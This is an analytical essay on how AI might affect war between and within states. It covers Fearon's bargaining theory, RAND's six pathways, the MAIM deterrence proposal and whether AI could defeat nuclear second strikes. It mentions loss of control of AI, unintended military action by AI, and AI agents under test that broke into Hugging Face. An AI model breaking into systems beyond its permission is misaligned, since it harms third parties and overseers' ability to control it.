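# AI and the risk of war: conflict between states compared with conflict within them

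## What counts as war, civil war and catastrophe

Researchers are studying how advances in artificial intelligence (AI) might change the chance of armed conflict and the number of people it would kill. Armed forces use AI in autonomous weapons, which draw most of the public debate, but also in logistics, cyberwarfare, communications and training (Maas 2023). Some analysts expect AI to cause or worsen wars between states. Others think it will do more harm within states, by setting citizens against each other, destroying jobs or helping a small group seize power. Comparing these fears requires fixed definitions of "war", "civil war" and "catastrophe", which people use loosely in everyday speech.

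### Thresholds

An interstate war is an armed conflict between the forces of two or more states that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year. A civil war has the same threshold but is fought between a state and an organised group inside it. Both definitions leave out a good deal of violence. Riots are excluded because they involve no organised army, unarmed civilians massacred by a government don't count as battle deaths, and a coup that succeeds overnight may kill far too few people to reach the threshold. Some of the worst harm that AI might do within a country would therefore not be counted as civil war.

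The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group that keeps one of the standard records of organised violence, also counts smaller conflicts. Its category of state-based conflict covers any fighting that involves at least one state and kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. This includes conflicts both between and within states, so a rise in the total could come from either.

A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. With a little over eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths, about 800,000 times the threshold for a war. Even the Second World War, the deadliest in history, fell far short, killing roughly 3 percent of the people then alive. A civil war is further limited by the size of the country's population. The United States holds about 4 percent of the world's people, so even a civil war that killed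 every American would not qualify unless it also killed people in other countries, for instance through nuclear weapons, a pandemic or famine. Only India and China have enough people to reach the threshold alone.

A bar this high is useful because it separates two questions. An argument can show that AI makes wars more frequent without showing that it could help to kill a tenth of humanity.

### War as a failed bargain

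Most arguments about AI and the causes of war rest on a theory from the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off if they agreed beforehand to whatever outcome the fighting would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them. He rejects the common answer that one side expected to gain more than it would lose, since a negotiated deal could have given that side the same gain with less loss.

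Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, say a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p. War costs A the amount cA and costs B the amount cB, both greater than zero. On average, then, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Now let them negotiate, with a share x for A and the rest, 1 − x, for B. A prefers the deal to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + cB. Every share between p − cA and p + cB leaves both of them better off than fighting. The width of this bargaining range is cA + cB, the combined waste that peace saves. (The costs here are relative to the stakes. A state with little to win has a large c even if it expects few casualties.)

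In Fearon's example, two players can keep 100 dollars if they agree on how to split it. Or each can pay 20 dollars to fight, with an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each player (half of 100, less 20), so neither should accept less than 30. Both would do better with an even split than by fighting, but the same is true if one gets 31 and the other 69.

In the same game, if A grows strong enough to win four times out of five, war is worth 60 dollars to A and nothing to B, so both do better with any split that gives A between 60 and 100. A will no longer accept 50, but B can still avoid war by offering more. If the odds stay even and the cost of fighting drops from 20 dollars to 5, the range narrows to between 45 and 55, but some splits are still better for both sides than war. A shift in power or a cheaper kind of war therefore does not explain a war on its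 own, though people often say it does.

The result rests on three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides disagree about it. Second, leaders do not prefer an even chance of winning the whole prize to a certain half of it (he allows Hitler as a possible exception). Third, the prize can be divided into shares of any size. The model also treats each state as a single rational actor that suffers the losses from its own wars. Fearon does not dismiss the cases where leaders misjudge what war will bring, or enjoy its gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, but he sets them aside. Several worries about AI concern such leaders.

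### What blocks a deal

Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. If both players in the 100-dollar game feel certain of victory, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and no split of 100 can give both of them 80. Much milder optimism can also rule out a deal. If each side puts its own chances above 70 percent, no split will satisfy both. The main danger of cheaper war is that it leaves less room for error, since that threshold falls to 55 percent if fighting costs only 5 dollars.

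War can break out even when the two sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose A can seize part of a territory, leaving B to accept the loss or fight. If A knew how much B would tolerate, it would take exactly that much. If A is unsure how much damage a war would do to B, seizing more gains A more if B gives way but is more likely to provoke a fight. Unless a war would also do A a lot of damage, A's best choice carries some chance of war.

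A cannot find out what B intends by asking, because B would give whichever answer made A take the least, and A knows this. To convince A, B has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and those steps carry a risk of war themselves. In Fearon's example, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Ten years earlier, before the Russo-Japanese War, the Japanese chief of staff had rated his country's chances as even, provided that it attacked at once, while Russian leaders felt almost sure of winning. Japan's intelligence service had given it more accurate information, but Japan could not correct the Russians by boasting about its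 army, because they had no reason to believe it.

Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that uncertainty about a rival's AI capabilities makes war more likely, so well-placed spies in the rival's leading project help to keep the peace. Sarah Kreps reaches a related conclusion in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. She places the main danger in a long period before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. During that period states must guess at each other's progress, and she suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks that speed is itself the problem because it pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

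A deal can also fail when everybody knows all the facts. In a commitment problem, one side will later have both the power and the motive to break whatever it signs today. Suppose a state expects a rival to overtake it. The rival, while still weak, has good reason to offer present and future concessions to avoid an attack, but no court or police force above the two states can enforce the future ones. If the coming shift in power is large enough compared with the harm a war would do, the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can, which scholars call preventive war. Fearon attributes such wars to the lack of a guarantee and denies that a shift in power alone could cause them. He also treats pre-emptive attacks and some wars over strategic territory as commitment problems. Delaney gives the war in Ukraine as a current example. On one reading of that war, Kyiv might accept some loss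 of land for a ceasefire, but without security guarantees it could not stop Russia from coming back every few years to take a little more.

Finally, some stakes may be indivisible. Fearon mentions the succession to the Spanish throne, the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. He accepts that indivisible stakes could lead to war in principle but doubts that this explains much in practice. States can pay each other, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, or trade one issue against another. They could even draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done with construction contracts. When leaders fail to find such a compromise, he suspects the reason is more often domestic politics than the nature of the stakes. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. A lottery with the same odds as the war would give each side the same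 prospects without the destruction, if something could hold the loser to the result.

Political scientists use the same model for civil wars, with a government and a rebel group in place of A and B, and a share of power, land or revenue as the prize. Fearon's own examples go beyond states to include Mafia families, and he names abortion as a domestic issue that might resist compromise. He also notes the usual distinction that a well-ordered state can punish those who use force, while no authority does this among states. A civil war begins when that punishment no longer deters. The commitment problem can then be worse than it is between states. States that make peace normally keep their armies, but rebels often have to disarm and then rely almost entirely on the government's promises.

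### Six ways AI could lead to war

Four researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have drawn up a list of the routes from AI to interstate war. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published it in 2025 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* under a title that gives away the verdict, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. In RAND's summary the six are:

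1. Shifts in the balance of power: AI gives a state military or economic advantages, and its leaders see new openings for aggression.
2. Preventive war: leaders who fear that a rival is about to gain such advantages consider attacking first.
3. Lower costs of aggression: AI reduces the human and material price of war, and with it the reluctance to start one.
4. Societal destabilisation: AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders try to deflect the anger outwards.
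5. Accidents: an AI system takes military action that nobody intended, through malfunction or loss of control, and starts or escalates a crisis.
6. Distorted decisions: AI tools that advise leaders give them wrong or very hawkish advice.

The bargaining model explains some of these better than others. Preventive war is the clearest case of the commitment problem. A shift in the balance of power moves the range of acceptable deals, and a fall in the expected losses from war shrinks it, but neither leads to war without bluffing, misjudgement or distrust. Bad advice can cause the misjudgement, with the same effect as Russia's overconfidence in 1904. Deflecting anger abroad makes sense only for leaders who do not personally suffer the war's losses, and an accident involves no decision to fight, at least at the start. The model also handles some motives poorly. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, which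 applies Fearon's causes to a period of very rapid AI progress, adds national pride, since leaders may refuse to give up any sovereignty even where global coordination requires it. The essay treats pride as a contributing factor that could not explain a war by itself.

Burdette and his co-authors think it unlikely that any of the six would directly trigger a major war. According to RAND, their general reasons are that leaders tend to manage crises and avoid escalating them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions, human oversight and crisis-management mechanisms limit the risk further. These are sensible grounds for a low starting estimate, but they all come from the period before advanced AI and depend on AI leaving the old restraints in place. Mueller himself, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about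 the technology, whether or not they are right, so even a rumour could weaken deterrence. The conclusion also covers only major wars directly triggered by AI, which leaves open the possibility of smaller wars and of wars in which AI is one cause among several.

Human oversight is the restraint that has since come under the most pressure. Writing in the same journal a year later, Slovic and Lin (2026) take a darker view. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they warn that existing systems could amplify the blind spots of human judgement, speed up escalation and overload decision-makers with information during a crisis. Two weeks earlier, in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, Ruberry (2026) had relayed a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel that spring after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. No war followed,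 so the episode could be evidence of the danger or evidence that the restraints work.

Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, expects nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to each other even after AGI. He sees the main threats as the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups, and mass subversion, the deliberate weakening of a society's trust and institutions from within. On this view, AI threatens a country mainly through what it lets people inside that country do, and war between great powers (states with global military reach, chiefly the United States, China and Russia) is the lesser worry.

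## Attacking a rival's AI programme before it succeeds

A state that expects a rival's AI programme to leave it helpless has a reason to attack while it still can. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to threaten such attacks, and they think the threats could keep the peace. They argue that no major power would stand by while a rival alone built superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might carelessly lose control of it. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

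### From espionage to missiles

A state trying to stop a rival's AI programme starts by having its intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where. Covert sabotage comes next. An insider tampers with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), or hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators looked for ordinary faults. If covert sabotage fails, the attacker can turn to overt cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or the power plant beside it. After that come physical strikes on the data centre, and then the usual steps of a great-power conflict, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt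 that physical strikes would be needed, since cheaper methods should be enough.

A government might try to protect its AI project by building the data centre underground. One objection is that this would add years to construction and make the data centre hard to cool and to refit with new chips. Another is that hackers and insiders could still reach it, and a rival could strike while it was being built.

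The arrangement is stable only under some demanding conditions. Each side must be able to see what the other is building and sabotage it. Each must also know that the other is ready to act, and in what order, or it may mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. Data centres should be far from cities so that a strike kills few people. Governments need a way to tell an attempt to build superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections. Governments also have to keep large stocks of AI chips away from groups that no threat would deter. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the choice is whether to add stabilising measures.

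The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails at an important point, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows with a formula. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike, and victory is worth V. The strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, retaliation would do damage D, and the attempt itself involves a loss of I. The strike breaks even when πV = (1 − π)D + I, so V has to be at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 100 and I is 1, V must be at least about 12 when the strike has a 90% chance of working, and at least 910 when it has a 10% chance. A secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack, does so much for peace because it lowers π.

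In this model, the loser of a race to AGI cannot retaliate afterwards, because the winner either dominates it in every domain or loses control of the AI, with disastrous results for both. A state can therefore punish its rival only before the rival succeeds. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) moves punishment to that earlier stage, but because the threat expires once the rival succeeds, the state making it also has a reason to act quickly.

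### What a declining state gains by fighting now

In the two-state bargaining model, suppose that A is the state in decline. The two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and A values both periods equally. If they fight in the first period, A wins with probability 0.8, and the winner keeps the prize for both periods. By the second period, B's AI programme has succeeded and A's chance of winning has dropped to 0.2. War in either period reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

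Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A. If A keeps the peace instead, the most B can offer in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, A could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so B need not leave it more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, so A attacks. A would attack even if it bargained harder. B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war in the second period and would never leave A more than 0.3, so peace would be worth at most 1.3.

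An immediate war leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. Suppose B hands over the whole prize now and promises A a share of 0.6 in the second period. A would get 1.6 in total and B would get 0.4, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 from an immediate war. B would gladly make that promise and might mean it. But A can foresee that B will be able to keep 0.9 in the second period instead of the promised 0.4, so the deal fails because of a commitment problem. B can't make up for this by offering more in the first period, because it has already offered everything.

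If the cost of war rises to 0.8, fighting at once is worth only 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 to A. Fighting in the second period would be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so A would give up the prize and B could take all of it. But B can still offer A up to 1 in the first period, and A has no reason to attack if it gets more than 0.8. With these odds, B can prevent an attack only when the cost of war is above 0.6.

An all-out nuclear war would seem to lie far above that, and a deniable cyberattack far below it, though a cyberattack also achieves much less than a war. But leaders who believe their country's existence is at stake will count even terrible losses as small, and Patell and Guest (2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*) think some might therefore accept a risk of nuclear war.

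They would fear the second period. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the extreme case, in which a state with overwhelming AI threatens another country's survival. In milder cases B can demand better terms without fighting, and an opportunistic war also requires one side to make a mistake. A's leaders may not yet believe in B's new strength, or B's leaders may overrate it, and both errors are easy to make when the weapons are untested. Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that the advantage would matter much on the battlefield. New ideas take time to become weapons, and he guesses that better surveillance and targeting will help defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. He adds that a superb arms industry would not let a state take over even North Korea. That argument depends on North Korea's nuclear weapons, so it offers little reassurance to countries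 that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that does.

Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that the attacker might also be a state that already has AGI, striking its competitors to stay ahead of them.

### Would leaders see the threat in time?

The calculation assumes that A's leaders are certain B will pull ahead. Suppose instead that they give this a probability q and expect the odds to stay at 0.8 otherwise. Since war costs 0.1, fighting in the second period is worth 0.7 to A if the odds haven't changed and 0.1 if B has pulled ahead. Peace is then worth up to 1.7 − 0.6q. This is less than the 1.5 from attacking only when q is more than one third, so A may gain from attacking even if its leaders aren't certain.

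Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that many governments are close to attacking a rival's AI programme. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, so policymakers will tend to dismiss the idea as science fiction. China does not talk or act in public as if it were racing to build one, and the claim that it is racing comes mostly from Americans. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American firms reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. In that case, its spies would want to copy American models rather than sabotage them.

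Disbelief could end quickly, though. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become especially likely if a rival's leading systems were visibly undergoing an "intelligence explosion", with each generation of AI building a better one. Hendrycks and Khoja rest much of their case on the same process. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had doubted that either side could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are perhaps only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems did all the research themselves.

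That speed also makes the threat hard to use. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI research has no red line as clear as the one in nuclear deterrence, where a government knows when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2023 that countries in an international moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the threat assumes some level of progress that outsiders can detect, and can interrupt early enough to keep smarter-than-human systems from appearing. A low threshold would make targets of ordinary commercial projects, while a high one might leave too little time for a cabinet to meet before such systems appeared.

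Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a long period of uncertainty is worse than a fast race. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's thresholds and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She wants to shorten the equivalent period for AI, and she expects AGI to help governments foresee how a rival will interpret their moves. Brundage replies, in effect, that the Cold War rivals had time to develop doctrines, military contacts and confidence-building measures. With AI, a point of no return could arrive, or seem to arrive, within weeks or months, and a government might feel it had to strike on incomplete information.

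Much of the disagreement is about how open rivals would be. Kreps assumes that they can follow each other's progress through published evaluations and the size of each other's computing clusters. She concedes that a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make all parties more secretive. If they are right, the fast, transparent race that Kreps recommends is the least likely kind, and a fast, secret race would combine the danger she warns of with the one Brundage warns of.

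Exaggerated claims about AI can make such an attack more likely even if the technology disappoints. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the claims of Hendrycks and colleagues as a leading example of hype about AI and strategic stability. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead to avoid overselling the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He also admits that the US government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies trying to attract investors. A foreign ministry could understandably believe those companies' promises of world-changing power.

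### Would an attack work?

Missiles could certainly hit data centres, which are large and immobile, but stopping a national AI programme is much harder. Mueller thinks that crippling America's AI industry by force would take more than a few strikes with low casualties, so a serious attempt would look like a war. Researchers would keep their knowledge, and companies can store copies of a trained model in several places. Hackers might get further at first. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading companies were still years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers, but Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Sabotage that only delays B postpones the second period of the calculation, and A will face the same choice again when the delay ends.

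*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on ballistic missiles alone. Companies have excellent reasons to improve their security, especially to stop thieves and terrorists from stealing their models. But better security would also remove a frightened rival's less violent options, leaving it to choose between bombing and doing nothing.

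It can also be hard to tell who is behind an attack. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, about a week passed before the company found that its agents were probably responsible. Had they broken into a Chinese state laboratory, both governments might have spent that week treating an accident as deliberate sabotage. Covert sabotage is also hard to deter, because an attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation.

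The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back but moved the work into a larger, secret enrichment programme. Inspectors learned its full size only after the Gulf War of 1991. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 was more successful, as Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States then bombed several, including the buried plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. The strikes did heavy damage, but afterwards inspectors could not verify where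 Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

In all of these cases the target had no nuclear weapons. Leaders have been far more hesitant with stronger opponents. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb. American officials studied a strike on China's programme before its first test in 1964 but dropped the idea, and in 1969 Soviet officials sounded out Washington about striking Chinese nuclear sites but did not go ahead. These leaders knew what an atomic bomb could do and still held back, so today's leaders seem even less likely to start a war over a technology that many of them doubt. The parallel is imperfect, because some people expect superintelligence to put the country that builds it in charge of the world, whereas the Soviet bomb only ended America's monopoly.

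Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They allow for an exception like the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington risked nuclear war to avoid a strategic setback. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status already divides the two countries. An AI race could help turn a crisis there into war without anyone deciding to attack an AI programme. That seems a more plausible route to war than a surprise attack on a data centre in Texas.

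### Making an attack less tempting

Mueller sorts the possible remedies into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means hardening, hiding and duplicating AI facilities so that an attack is not worthwhile. This is expensive up front, and an enemy can look for remaining weak spots. Punishment means threatening to retaliate, which is credible against a missile barrage but much less so against a small intrusion of uncertain origin. Threatening to retaliate in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy better ones. Reassurance means making peace look more attractive through openness, shared technology or even leaving one's own data centres exposed to attack. The remedies conflict with one another, most plainly because a state cannot both harden a data centre and leave it exposed.

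*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the United States' lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap. It proposes credible commitments to respond to the theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure, for example with economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. A detailed, largely classified framework would guide officials, while the public statement would be deliberately less specific. These commitments might discourage theft, but they would do little to stop a government that feared for its survival. The vague public statement is also hard to reconcile with the clear escalation ladder that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) needs.

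Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not trample them even if powerful AI made that easy. In the calculation above, B has to convince A that A will get a decent share in the second period. Some of their methods are costly signals, such as public pledges that would be embarrassing to break. Others are "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling difficult or impossible. They consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI systems behave, using hardware that keeps those systems from having certain capabilities, and adopting new rules on war powers. More speculative ideas, such as escrow mechanisms and automatic degradation, depend partly on technology that does not exist yet.

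An aggressive government could make every reassuring gesture, wait until it had overwhelming power and then break its word. The penalty for doing so has to outweigh an enormous gain, and ordinary embarrassment will not. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the deception succeeds. Intentions can also change, so a sincere promise from one administration is a poor guide to what the next will do, or to how the same people will behave once domination is within reach. The independence of American AI companies may not reassure anyone either. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked its abilities to American state power.

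Restraint can still be useful without being fully convincing. An adversary may be unsure whether decisive superiority is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it to trample others. If its leaders put each of these at 70 percent, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of the feared outcome is about 34 percent, just over the one-third threshold for war in the example. If restraint lowers the last figure to 50 percent, the total falls below 25 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why modest measures might prevent a war when leaders are unsure, even though they would fail if leaders were certain. Patell and Guest add that the reassurance may only have to last until the adversary catches up.

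The two governments have started to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

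An incident channel could help after something like the Hugging Face break-in, when one government needs to tell another quickly that an attack was not deliberate. Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, so this channel may have come early. The channel cannot solve the commitment problem, because it does not bind anyone's future behaviour. The dialogue might do more if it covered safety research. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, and recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, either country could publish its safety methods without having to trust the other's promises.

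## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

A country that falls behind in AI has less to fear if it can still destroy the leading country's cities. Every state with a secure second strike can do this, so the worry that one country will dominate the rest depends partly on whether AI could take that ability away. In a March 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described three ways a state could remove a rival's ability to retaliate. It could find and destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could cut the communications that the rival's leaders need to order retaliation. Or it could build missile defences that stop whatever the rival fires.

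### The case that nuclear war could become winnable

In 2017 RAND held three workshops for AI researchers and nuclear specialists. Geist and Lohn wrote afterwards in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that AI could, in an extreme case, end mutual assured destruction and make nuclear war winnable. Their main example was the mobile launcher, a large truck that carries a nuclear missile. Russia and China rely heavily on these trucks because an enemy already knows where their missile silos are.

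A truck-mounted launcher can drive away while a warhead is in flight. In RAND's model, an attacker needed three 475-kiloton warheads, each with a ten-minute flight, or five 100-kiloton warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one launcher. Destroying 100 launchers would take 300 of the larger warheads. An attacker firing cruise missiles from nearby would need only one or two per launcher, and even conventional weapons might be enough from a few minutes' flight away. AI could help track the launchers, but the attacker would still have to station its weapons close by, and each opportunity to strike would last only minutes.

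The workshop participants disagreed about whether the tracking would work. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought AI could do it. Another, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that learn to produce convincing fakes, thought states could fool the tracking system.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that disarming a major nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to spot trucks and the wakes of submarines, laser satellites to search the sea to a depth of 200 metres, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors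 in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived. He also expects accurate missiles with small warheads to reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which would make leaders less reluctant to use them.

Pimpale's example of missile defence assumes a larger saving than he predicts. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and an interceptor costs 10 million, the attacker can bankrupt the defender. He supposes that AI reverses this by cutting the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to 100,000 dollars. The tenfold fall he predicts would only make the two weapons equally expensive.

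Even a tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic given the accounts Pimpale cites, which come from two American rocket companies. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the costs would remain. Pimpale replies that components would also get cheaper, and that military projects involve even more paperwork than commercial ones. He may be right, but his argument also depends on the rival getting almost none of the same savings on its missiles and decoys.

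### Fearon's reply

Fearon's essay for Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, starts from what even a very capable AI would struggle to do. He thinks people can't have a useful discussion about policy if they may credit AGI with any power that the laws of physics allow. He admits he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the top five problems.

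His first objection is that nobody can test a disarming strike. Air traffic control is also very complicated, but it runs every day, so engineers can learn from its failures. A first strike happens once, against an enemy trying to spoil it. AI might improve the simulations, but they would still rest on guesses about how the enemy's forces behave, and planners would have no good way to tell whether the new forecasts were better than the old ones.

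The attack would also involve thousands of steps, from the sensors that locate the weapons to the crews and missiles that destroy them. Replacing the crews with machines would remove some human errors but add more hardware and software that could fail. The defender can make things harder with decoys and by acting at random. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose between two routes, no amount of intelligence will predict the choice, because the necessary information isn't available to anyone outside the room. (This protects a launcher from prediction, though a satellite may still see where it goes.)

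Fearon recommends protecting nuclear command networks from hacking through stricter air-gapping, which means keeping them physically separate from other networks. For messages that have to travel by radio, he suggests strong encryption together with printed tables of random codes. He also points out that disabling a command network helps an attacker only temporarily. The weapons still exist, so the attacker has to destroy them or overthrow the government before the network is restored.

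Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia's worries about American missile defence have already contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that a frightened state could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, states could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

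Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state matters because nuclear weapons change how states bargain. Fearon compares a war without them to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which states bid by risking nuclear war or launching limited nuclear strikes. The side that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding as long as its weapons survive, so the outcome depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger. Winter-Levy gives Russia as an example. The American economy is about 15 times larger than Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues that Russian leaders care about most.

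Auctions can end badly if both sides care a great deal, as Fearon thinks they might in disputes like those over Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan. His argument that AI won't make it safe for one great power to conquer another therefore doesn't rule out a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

### Combining what the sensors see

An AI system hunting for launchers would have to work out which fragments of information from satellites, drones and intercepted messages belonged to the same vehicle, a problem known as sensor fusion. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND paper, argued in a 2023 book that this problem rules out a splendid first strike. As Fearon summarises the argument, results in theoretical computer science show that the attacker would have too little information and face too much complexity, however good its computers were. Geist thinks this may hold even for quantum computers.

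If two satellites each see ten trucks, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair up the sightings. With a third satellite, there are about 13 trillion ways to match all three lists. Computers can find the best match between two lists quickly, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more. Cheap decoys make the lists longer.

A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be manageable in practice, and tracking systems often do well with approximate answers. Geist's point about the lack of information is more convincing. If a dummy truck looks the same as a real one to every sensor, a faster computer won't tell them apart. The attacker would have to hit every truck, real or dummy, and at three warheads each, 100 launchers and 900 decoys would take 3,000 warheads, far more than the United States has deployed. AI can also help the defender to deceive. *How Artificial Intelligence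 Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a RAND paper by Burdette, Geist and others, advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit deception and large numbers.

### The odds of destroying a hundred launchers

Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90 percent.

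These figures have to cover every step of the attack. If destroying a launcher takes five steps that each work 99 percent of the time, the attacker has about a 95 percent chance of destroying one launcher and less than a 1 percent chance of destroying all 100.

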